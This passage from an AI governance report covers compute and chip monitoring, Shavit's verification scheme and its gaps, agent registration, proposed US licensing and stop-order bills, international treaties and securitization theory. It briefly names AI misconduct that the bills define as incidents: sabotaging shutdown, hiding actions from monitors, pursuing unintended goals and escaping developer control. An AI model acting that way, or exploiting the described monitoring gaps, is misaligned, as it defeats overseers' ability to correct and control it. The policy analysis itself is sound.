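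This wouldn't require much new information, because cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour and already know how much computing each customer buys. A customer that rents 500 chips for a month gets 15,000 chip-days, about 0.5 per cent of what a 10^26 training run needs, so the regulator can ignore it. The provider may also be able to tell training from ordinary use without reading the customer's data, because chips that serve the public need constant internet traffic, while chips in a training run mostly read data stored on site. But neither measurement would show whether a customer was training a dangerous model or a harmless one.

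A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report on it. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, addressed this by requiring companies with large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. To find undeclared clusters, officials could check satellite images for construction and look for large new power connections. These signs are weaker evidence of AI use than of a data centre's existence, since most large data centres run general-purpose hardware.

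A record of chip sales would be more precise. Under the version that Sastry and colleagues discuss, manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip, and each chip would carry a unique identifier. If a company missing from the AI register owned 40,000 of these chips, officials could identify it from the sales record and visit it. But the record wouldn't show whether the company was using the chips to train a model, using them to forecast the weather, or not using them at all.

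An office that knew every developer's chips and largest training runs would know more about the state of the industry than any single company does, so its records would interest foreign spies and commercial rivals. Sastry and colleagues warn that a leak could undermine the policy by helping others catch up. They would exclude small-scale computing from monitoring, partly to protect privacy.

### Checking what the chips did

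To distinguish one large computation from another, inspectors need some evidence of what the chips were doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how they might get it without seeing a company's data or models. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind built in 2022.)

During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights in its memory. In Shavit's design, software built into the chip saves a copy of that piece at random moments, together with a hash, a short code that in practice only that copy could produce. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random from a list of all the developer owns, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that accounts for them. The two sides then check, without repeating the whole run, whether the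 transcript would have produced the saved weights. If so, inspectors can establish how much compute the run used, what kind of data went into it and how well the model performs on agreed tests.

Inspectors don't have to visit every chip. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of a forbidden run, and p the chance of detection that the inspectors want. The number of chips they must check is roughly:

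n ≈ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose Corvane owns 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each chip saves a copy of the model's weights about once every ten days, 95 per cent of the chips in the run will hold at least one copy after 30 days. That is about 28.5 per cent of all Corvane's chips, so inspectors need to check only seven chips for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. If the run used 300 chips, they would have to check about 800. Copies saved before the run passed the legal limit are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

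Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the world would need. He assumed a global stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. For a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. More inspectors would be needed if there were more chips, and fewer if the training runs were larger.

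The staffing looks manageable, but the technology is unfinished. Shavit presented the design as a list of problems for others to solve. One was that the same chips do unrelated work, such as climate modelling, and nobody had a reliable way to tell from a chip alone which work to log. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. The design doesn't cover small training runs or most fine-tuning, and once a model exists, people can copy its weights without leaving a record on the chips. Shavit thought extending the system to personal computers would be ethically unacceptable.

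Governments have made little progress since then and still rely on developers' own compute figures. Even a perfect record of large training runs would miss some of the gains developers now get from post-training and computation during use.

### Identifying agents

Chip records do little to help monitor individual agents, because each one uses so little compute. Hadfield would register the agents themselves, mainly so that someone is responsible for their commercial dealings. She borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, who imagined telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might hire people, set prices and sign contracts with suppliers, who would need somebody to sue if it failed to pay them.

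In mid-2025, agents such as OpenAI's Operator still stopped to let the user enter a name and card number before buying anything, so the seller knew who was responsible. AI companies want agents that can work for days without such interruptions. Hadfield would give each agent a lasting public identity that others could trace, much as states do with corporations.

The entry's contents would depend on who is liable for the agent's actions. If the law made the user or the developer liable, the entry would name that person or company. If a legislature instead made agents legal persons, as legislatures have done with corporations, the entry would record the agent's own assets and obligations. Private identification schemes could cover only their own members, so Hadfield thinks a public register would be necessary to protect everyone else.

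Businesses would have to check an agent's registration, and the authority could revoke it, as in her scheme for models. Officials would not need access to the underlying model. This could work well in ordinary commerce, since an agent that nobody will trade with is of little use to its owner.

Registration would do much less about the kind of incident that worried lawmakers in 2026, because an agent can break into a server without showing its registration. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if investigators can trace an agent's output to a particular model, the cloud company hosting the model could shut it down and identify the customer responsible. Hugging Face might then have learned from a hosting company who was attacking it, instead of waiting for OpenAI to recognise its own agents.

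## Who would hold the power to permit or stop AI systems

Officials can use registers, audits and tests to learn what a model can do. Someone then has to decide what happens to it, and the evidence will often be mixed. METR's mixed verdict on Anthropic's models is one example. A reviewer can publish such a verdict without resolving it, but a government with the power to permit or stop a model has to decide whether it runs.

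Mistakes also do more harm at this point. An official who asks Corvane for an unnecessary document wastes a few hours of work. If the same official wrongly blocks the large model, Corvane loses the use of a system that cost $150 million to train, and the public loses whatever good it would have done. An official who wrongly lets the model through may share the blame for a disaster. A law on control therefore has to settle who decides, what evidence they need and what happens to the model while they decide.

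### Three legal forms

If the law requires a licence in advance, Corvane may not train or release a model until an authority agrees. Corvane has to supply the evidence, and it cannot proceed while the authority is slow or undecided. If the law instead lets an agency issue stop orders, Corvane may go ahead until an official tells it to halt, and it must obey the order before challenging it. If the agency needs a court order, Corvane may keep running the model unless the official persuades a judge to stop it.

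The choice between these forms matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is with AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the arguments about who should bear the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and wants tests that would convince policymakers and the public. A model that answers hard questions about biology can't necessarily help an amateur make a weapon, so he suggests a randomised trial to find out whether it can.

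Regulators cannot currently get proof that an advanced AI system is safe, and courts cannot get proof that one is dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A licensing law that required proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban. A workable law would have to accept weaker evidence, such as a reasoned case that particular safeguards keep the risk below a set limit. A court that required proof of danger before stopping a system would probably act only after somebody had been hurt.

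### Licences in advance

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Representative Jayapal's National AI Charter framework would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, and smaller ones to get a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would come up for reapproval every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would also have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility and win federal approval. Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger.

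Much of the framework has little to do with dangerous models. No company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, boards would include a union representative, and companies would need permission to use copyrighted work. Corvane could lose its right to operate over a labour dispute even if its models were safe. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", which is a serious omission because operating without a charter would be illegal.

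*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concentrates on catastrophic risk. It proposes that countries turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for managing the model's risks and shutting it down. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

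Corvane's medium and large models would need training licences, but its small one would not. The compute licence would apply much more widely. About 320 A100 chips running at their rated speed would reach its limit, and a data centre of that size would take just over three years to perform 10^25 operations. Such a low limit makes most sense as a way to stop developers from splitting one training run across many small sites, but it would also cover many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

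ControlAI would also ban some capabilities outright, even in models below the thresholds. The regulator could delete a system that broke a ban, withdraw its developer's licences and pursue a criminal case. One ban covers AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, it would outlaw much of what frontier companies now do. Anthropic, for example, uses AI in its own research, and METR went into the company to measure how much this was speeding the research up.

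In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Every developer would have to wait for Congress and the president to set up the agency, whereas under a licensing law a developer waits for a decision on its own model.

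### Orders from an agency

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the secretary of homeland security the power to stop AI systems. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds count even if no one is harmed, including a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding what it is doing from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

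The secretary's order must be proportionate and could range from suspending one customer's account to shutting the whole system down. Corvane would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would then have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site. Ignoring an order could cost Corvane up to $20 million a day.

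The bill would give the secretary surprisingly little power to prevent incidents. The secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow, restrict or suspend a system when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident, but could give orders only after an incident has happened. Until then, the company alone would decide whether to intervene.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary intervene earlier, by suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses roughly California's figures for a catastrophe. It defines "imminent" as "present or impending", but this applies to the risk, so the harm itself could be far off. The secretary could therefore find such a risk in many strong models or in none, depending on how willing they are to intervene.

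The secretary would act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Corvane therefore could not escape an order by distilling the banned model into a smaller one. Deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison.

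The rest of the bill would help the secretary find out about dangerous models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a public registry of large frontier developers, run by a new under secretary for AI security. The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verifier that could access unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act is close to a full regime, although its monitoring covers only the largest developers and nobody would need a licence to build a model.

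### Orders from a judge

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

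Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer and report imminent risks within 72 hours, much as verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act. The damage figures are also similar. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets an official stop a model before justifying the decision, while Anthropic would require the justification first. That order obviously benefits Anthropic, but anyone who distrusts the officials would also have reason to prefer it.

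| Proposal | Legal form | Who decides | What someone has to show | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter | Licence for companies and for high-risk systems | Congress or a new authority for companies; the federal government for systems | The company shows that the system is safe | Framework published in October, not yet a bill |
| ControlAI's regulator | Licences for training, computing and applications | National regulator | The developer shows how it will manage the risks | Advocacy proposal |
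| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Agency stop order | Secretary of homeland security | The secretary determines that an incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Agency stop order | Secretary of commerce | The secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Court order | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The department shows a near-term risk above the damage limits | Early private draft |

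Both House bills may expire within weeks. Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) counts three working weeks between the Thanksgiving recess and the end of the session, and any bill that hasn't reached the president by the end of the year must be reintroduced in January. Representative Ted Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then, Broadband Breakfast reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

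The Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, fewer than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Creating any of these powers would therefore require either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. His June order expressly stopped short of compulsory licensing.

### One dangerous model under each form

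Suppose Corvane plans to release its large model on 1 June. On 10 May, its testers find that the model can break into a simulated power grid's control system without human help. Corvane believes its filters will stop customers from using this ability, but an outside verifier isn't convinced.

Under a release licence like Jayapal's, the model can't go on the market until federal officials approve it, even if their tests take four months. Officials don't have to prove anything, and they could approve the model on condition that Corvane improves its filters. But in the meantime Corvane could keep using the model internally, which is how the worst incidents of 2026 began. ControlAI's training licence covers the earlier stage, but the regulator would have granted it before anyone knew about the ability, and would now have to withdraw it or order a shutdown.

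The Kill Switch Act would not help before release, because Corvane found the ability in a structured test, nobody has been harmed, and the company hasn't offered the model to anyone. If the released model later attacked a real grid in pursuit of a goal nobody had given it, the secretary could act without waiting for damage to reach $100 million.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier might refer the case on 13 May and the commerce secretary might serve a provisional order on 15 May. The order could be narrow, forbidding release until Corvane installs a particular safeguard and allowing internal use only on an isolated network. Corvane would probably reply that a model kept on its own servers poses no impending risk, and the secretary would point to the release date.

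Corvane would have until 25 May to ask for a hearing. The secretary would then have 30 days, until 24 June at the latest, to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. The provisional order would lapse no later than 29 June. If the secretary issued a final order that day, it would last until 27 September unless renewed.

No judge could review the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would ever decide whether it had been justified. A secretary with a weak case could thus keep Corvane's model off the market for more than six weeks, a long time in this industry, and then drop the matter. The bill limits the damage by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

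Under Anthropic's draft, the government's lawyers would go to court with the verifier's findings. In an emergency, federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or so, usually for up to two weeks, and then hear arguments about a longer order. It would be harder for the department to prove that a result from a simulated grid shows a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, while Corvane's experts explained how real grids differ from the simulation.

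If the judge hadn't ruled by 1 June, Corvane could release the model. A ruling on 3 June would still be useful if the model ran on Corvane's own servers, but it would come too late if Corvane had published the weights on 1 June, because people would already have copies. An automatic hold of a few days, from the government's request until the judge's first ruling, would largely prevent this problem and do the company little harm.

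### Exposure to abuse

Licensing gives officials the most leverage, because they can hurt a company just by not approving its application. An official who disliked Corvane's politics could keep asking for more tests. Jayapal's framework carries more of this risk than the bank charters she models it on, because a regulator grants national bank charters. Under her plan, every large AI company would need the approval of elected politicians, and would need it again ten years later. Large companies can also afford long applications better than smaller competitors.

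Stop orders are easier to misuse quickly. Under the Kill Switch Act, Corvane would have 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. Corvane could then go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no standard of proof.

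The FRONTIER Act has better protections. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, and the commerce secretary would have to publish final orders and lift any order once the risk had passed. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president who wanted to punish an AI company could not simply announce that its model was too dangerous. But the president could still pressure the secretary, whom he can dismiss, and the secretary chooses the official who runs the hearing.

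Officials can also abuse a power by refusing to use it. Lau and colleagues describe complaints about how the Commerce Department handled Megaspeed, a data centre company accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. According to The New York Times, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until they were contacted by lawyers for Nvidia, which had sold the company chips. The case then went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. The department says it followed proper procedure, and nobody has shown otherwise.

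The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would nevertheless rely on that department to act against some of the country's most valuable companies. A judge can restrain an overzealous secretary but can do little about a passive one, because courts decide only the cases that someone brings. Anthropic's draft would make a passive secretary more dangerous by shutting out every other agency. A sensible remedy would be to let an evaluator or a group of state attorneys general take an urgent case to the same judge.

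### What the institution would need

Whoever holds the power needs a clear legal mandate that covers a model before its release and inside its developer's offices. The FRONTIER Act provides this mandate, but the Kill Switch Act largely does not. Even with the mandate, verifiers could not start work on the first day, because the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write the rules for them, and they would then have to apply for licences.

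The institution also needs people who can judge whether a test result is meaningful. ControlAI would add a scientific advisory group to its regulator. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the technical work to the verifiers, which may be realistic given New York's slow start in staffing its own office. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it had checked turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to report the weaknesses they find. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the verifiers' independence and the state of the market for their services.

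If a government shutdown closed a licensing office, no company could get approval and every new model would wait, whereas closing an office that issues stop orders would let every new model go ahead. Another shutdown was possible because Congress had funded the US government only until 11 December 2026. Jayapal would fund her proposed authority through charter fees, which could spare it these interruptions but would make it depend on the companies it regulates. A flat levy on every company above the threshold, whether or not its application succeeds, would remove the authority's incentive to approve applications.

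The independence of auditors and verifiers from industry depends partly on who pays them. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor and the company it audits could have no financial interest in each other, though the company could pay for the audit. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources and satisfy conflict-of-interest rules. These rules are stricter than some of the voluntary arrangements of 2026, such as Accenture's with Anthropic. But each developer would still hire its own verifier, and a verifier that frightened its clients might soon lose them all. An authority that assigned verifiers to companies would avoid this problem.

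The institution would also hold secrets worth stealing. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' confidential filings from public records laws, and the FRONTIER Act requires a secure method for submitting assessments. It is harder to keep information secret while giving a company a fair appeal. At a FRONTIER Act hearing, Corvane would see all the information the secretary had relied on, as it should, and this might include a warning from one of its own employees.

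*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, points out that the bill as introduced lets members of the public report incidents confidentially but does not protect employees who do so. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected whistleblowers across the industry. Leaving employees unprotected looks like a serious omission, because employees were well placed to see the warning signs inside OpenAI.

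Finally, authorities have to share what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already have. The idea suits New York because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. It is cheap and could start soon, but it would pass on only what companies had told New York, under the state's narrow definition of an incident. The receiving states would also need to keep the reports confidential under their own public records laws. More officials would learn about a danger, but the exchange would not give them any new power to stop it.

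Congress has not yet decided how far states may regulate AI on their own. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would send federal reports to state attorneys general who asked for them, but would bar states from imposing their own new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements. Trahan's outline of 19 November would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she hasn't published the full text.

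*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and catastrophic risks to the federal government. That division makes sense for stop orders, since Corvane could hardly obey two governments that set conflicting conditions for the same model. Overlapping laws on reporting and audits do less harm, and they let states protect the public if federal officials fail to act.

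### Reach across borders

A national law covers only the companies and data centres that its officials can reach. The FRONTIER Act would bind Corvane's affiliates, but an American court can't send anyone to switch off a server in another country, and a foreign developer with no business in the United States could ignore its orders. Regulating all systems above a threshold therefore requires similar laws wherever someone could train such a system, or a way to keep the necessary chips out of places without such laws. Scholefield and colleagues add that harm from AI crosses borders, and that competing states may neglect safety unless they agree on common rules.

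Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses nuclear energy as his model. He starts with national regulators, which would gradually introduce licences for both development and release. At first, companies would only notify them of large training runs. Later, companies would have to submit a risk assessment and perhaps obtain approval before starting, as the organisers of rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do. Regulators might eventually decide on releases too, using independent tests. If a system did badly, they could ask for better safeguards or more training.

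An International AI Agency would make the national systems consistent and check that they worked. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would both spread the benefits of the technology and monitor safeguards. It could grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, and its inspections of data centres would begin as a trial.

A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would support the agency. States would first set up a register of advanced chips, then use random audits to track each chip from owner to owner. Only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the best chips. Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs.

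Belfield thinks that AI may be easier to control than nuclear material because fewer companies make the key goods. The sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers watch each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. But Belfield concedes that the scheme becomes much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, break the link between progress and ever larger training runs. That link has already weakened for any given level of ability, because the compute required has fallen, though it still holds fairly well for the most capable models.

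### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate training above a set amount of compute. The proposed amounts vary widely. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10^21 FLOP, which thousands of ordinary businesses could reach. A group led by Robert Trager proposes 10^24 FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10^25.

Some plans add a higher threshold above which only an international laboratory could build models. Tolga Bilge would set it at 10^23 FLOP and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under his proposed treaty, Corvane couldn't build any of its three models, and nobody could build the large one.

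Scholefield and colleagues recommend a more moderate treaty that would set a compute threshold and require audits of the models, information security and management of any developer above it. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Development above the threshold would be legal as long as the audits went well, so members would not have to agree now on a permanent ban. Existing institutes could start much of this work soon, and members could adjust the requirements as testing improved.

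The power to pause is the hardest part to put into practice. The institutes would have to agree on which risks are unacceptable, even though their own tests can't establish whether a model is safe, and a national government would have to enforce their decision. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's emergency order the only way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the section of the Act on these orders. If the network wanted Corvane to halt on that ground, it would have to persuade the secretary to issue the order, or Congress would first have to pass a law making the network's decisions binding.

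### Why a state would join, and what happens if one doesn't

The main incentive in Belfield's proposal is access to chips. A country that wants to train or run advanced AI but can't make its own chips would have to accept inspections to get them. The agency would also offer a share in research and other benefits. Governments might also value assurance that their rivals faced the same limits, but only if they trusted the inspections.

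The chip incentive depends on a consistent export policy, which the United States hasn't had. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had been shipped. Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. At the rate assumed earlier, that many chips working together could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in just over three days. Chinese developers had also been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, and the department addressed this loophole only in November. A chip agreement that ignored rented computing would therefore let a country stay outside the agreement and still train large models.

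If a small country without its own chip industry stayed out, the members could refuse to supply it with chips. It could still use the chips it already had, but those would become outdated. A country that hosted large data centres for foreign customers would be a bigger problem, because developers could move their training there. Members would have to stop their own companies from renting that capacity.

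If the United States or China stayed out, the agreement would fail at its main purpose. The United States designs most of the best chips and hosts many of the leading developers. If China stayed out, American companies would argue that inspections and pauses were giving a rival the lead, and an American president would find that hard to ignore. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of his plan, after the United States and its allies have built a joint project. By then China would have had years to develop its own chips and would have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for foreign ones.

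## What it means to treat AI as a security threat

An international agreement on AI would require rival governments to open their data centres to inspectors and halt projects that might be putting them ahead. Governments rarely accept such demands for an ordinary industry, but they have sometimes accepted comparable ones when they believed survival was at stake. Scholars call the shift towards seeing an issue as a threat to survival "securitization", and have studied it since the 1990s, long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

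### How a claim of danger succeeds

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who with their colleagues are known as the Copenhagen School, gave the standard account of how issues come to be treated as security threats in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing to be protected. The actor then asks an audience to accept extraordinary measures. If the audience agrees, the issue leaves ordinary politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) contrasts this with political issues that people settle within the normal legal system and typically debate in public.

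Suppose a president tells Congress that a rival country's AI could disable American nuclear forces within a year, and asks for the power to seize Corvane's data centres. The president is the securitizing actor, the United States is the referent object and Congress is the audience. The president has securitized AI if Congress grants the power, but has only made a "securitizing move" if Congress refers the request to a committee and never acts on it.

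The Copenhagen School calls a security claim a speech act, meaning that a speaker does something by saying it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the 1998 book's comparison with placing a bet, making a promise or naming a ship. Just as a promise creates an obligation, a security claim gives the government permission to act if the audience accepts it.

Securitization theory explains how a claim that something threatens security gains acceptance, not whether the claim is true. According to E-International Relations, an issue becomes a security issue because an actor has defined it as one, whether or not it objectively threatens the state. A government can therefore securitize a fairly harmless issue and neglect a lethal one. Facts still matter, since some claims are much easier to believe than others. But showing that a government has securitized AI does not show that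 AI is dangerous or that anyone has exaggerated the danger.

The spread of one well-known warning about AI suggests that such warnings can reach the top of government before the academic case for them is solid. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. They also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims without adequate support.

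That review is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because Bareis and his co-authors ran their search in September 2024 and excluded the reports and essays where much of the debate takes place. The speech is also a doubtful example of successful securitization. Von der Leyen used the language of survival, but the EU then regulated AI through an ordinary law that took years to negotiate.

Critics of the Copenhagen School think it treats the audience too simply. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* objects that in the original account the audience can only accept or refuse. Congress might give the president a reporting law but refuse the seizures, and the theory doesn't specify how much Congress has to grant before AI counts as securitized. Scholars also have no agreed test for when a measure becomes extraordinary.

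Securitization research has other limits. *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory* (Baele and Jalea, 2021) reviewed 171 papers from 15 journals and found that theory had developed faster than other parts of the field. It also notes complaints that the theory is too centred on Europe. The theory's vocabulary is useful for describing a political change but much less reliable for predicting one.

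### Security without an emergency

Another group of scholars, the Paris School, pays less attention to speeches. Its best-known member, the political scientist Didier Bigo, studies what police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts do every day. On this view, officials can make something a security matter by building a database, sharing a watch list or deciding whom to search. They needn't announce an emergency or ask the public to approve.

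American AI policy includes much of this routine work. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) cites the growing involvement of the Department of Homeland Security, including its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The NSA director's role in choosing the models for President Trump's voluntary scheme is another example.

The Copenhagen and Paris schools could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the United States has securitized AI. A Copenhagen scholar would ask who claimed that AI threatened the nation's survival, who accepted the claim and what exceptional power followed. That scholar might conclude that a voluntary testing scheme does not amount to securitization. A Paris scholar could reply that it does, because an intelligence agency is already sorting commercial products by how dangerous they are.

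They would also watch for different kinds of abuse. A follower of the Copenhagen School would worry most about a president declaring an emergency, while a follower of the Paris School would worry about a routine register that officials set up for contact details and intelligence agencies gradually start using for surveillance. In the second case, there would be no declaration for a court or legislature to examine.

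### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Most talk of danger doesn't claim that survival is at stake, so some scholars distinguish between threats and risks. Olaf Corry developed this distinction in a 2012 study of climate policy, and Mark Rhinard and colleagues turned it into a three-part scheme in 2024. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply that scheme to AI.

Suppose Corvane finds that its large model is good at designing pathogens. Under the scheme's threat-based securitization, officials treat this as a threat and look for an enemy, perhaps a hostile state about to steal the weights. They want to defend the country against that enemy, and they use its existence to justify secrecy and freedom from the usual constraints.

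Under risk-based securitization, officials look instead for conditions that could lead to harm. They might require more tests, set a safety margin below the level of ability that worries them, and require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers. They don't need an enemy, and they expect to manage the danger for as long as the technology exists. Officials who treat the model as a matter of ordinary politics would weigh its help with vaccines against its dangers and costs, and settle on a compromise.

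The risk-based approach has its own drawbacks, although it looks milder. A risk can justify precautions indefinitely, whereas an emergency may end when the enemy is beaten or makes peace. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that the risk-based approach can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves. They still prefer it to threat-based securitization, because countries can cooperate more easily on a shared risk than on a threat that each sees in the other. In the long run, they would like ordinary politics to deal with AI.

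### The language of 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the kind of language Americans use about AI. They selected 25 "speech acts", including government reports, statements by scientists and other experts, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages by theme, using 30 codes such as "risk" and "adversary". They applied "security" most often, 1,367 times, followed by "risk" at 1,135. They applied "threat" only 383 times.

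They also counted how often two codes occurred together. The table gives some of their counts, with the ratio of risk to threat added in the last column.

| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" | Risk-to-threat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 | 1.6 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 | 7.6 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 | 9.4 |
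| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 | 2.5 |

Across all the texts, "risk" was about three times as common as "threat", so a word with no special connection to either would appear with "risk" about three times as often as with "threat". For "regulation" and "control" the ratio was far higher, while "security" was more closely associated with "threat". "Regulation" and "adversary" occurred together only once, so these writers rarely had an enemy in mind when they discussed rules for AI.

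The contrast is clearest between two official documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.32 per cent of all codings and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the same figures were 3.34 and 10.67 per cent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The authors think an institution's purpose helps explain its language, since a commission on national security will naturally look for threats. They also considered whether the president's party made a difference, but had too few documents to tell.

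Two of the texts used no security language of either kind. The scientists and other experts mostly wrote about danger to humanity as a whole. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, scientists called for international governance of catastrophic risks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the language of that call as risk-based, but they classify the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat-based because it warns of extinction and compares AI with nuclear war.

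These results are suggestive, but the sample is small, and the researchers chose government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The prominence of "security" is therefore partly a result of the selection. Long reports also contribute far more codings than short statements. And "control" can refer to a government's power over companies, people's power over machines or limits on exports, so its link with risk is hard to interpret.

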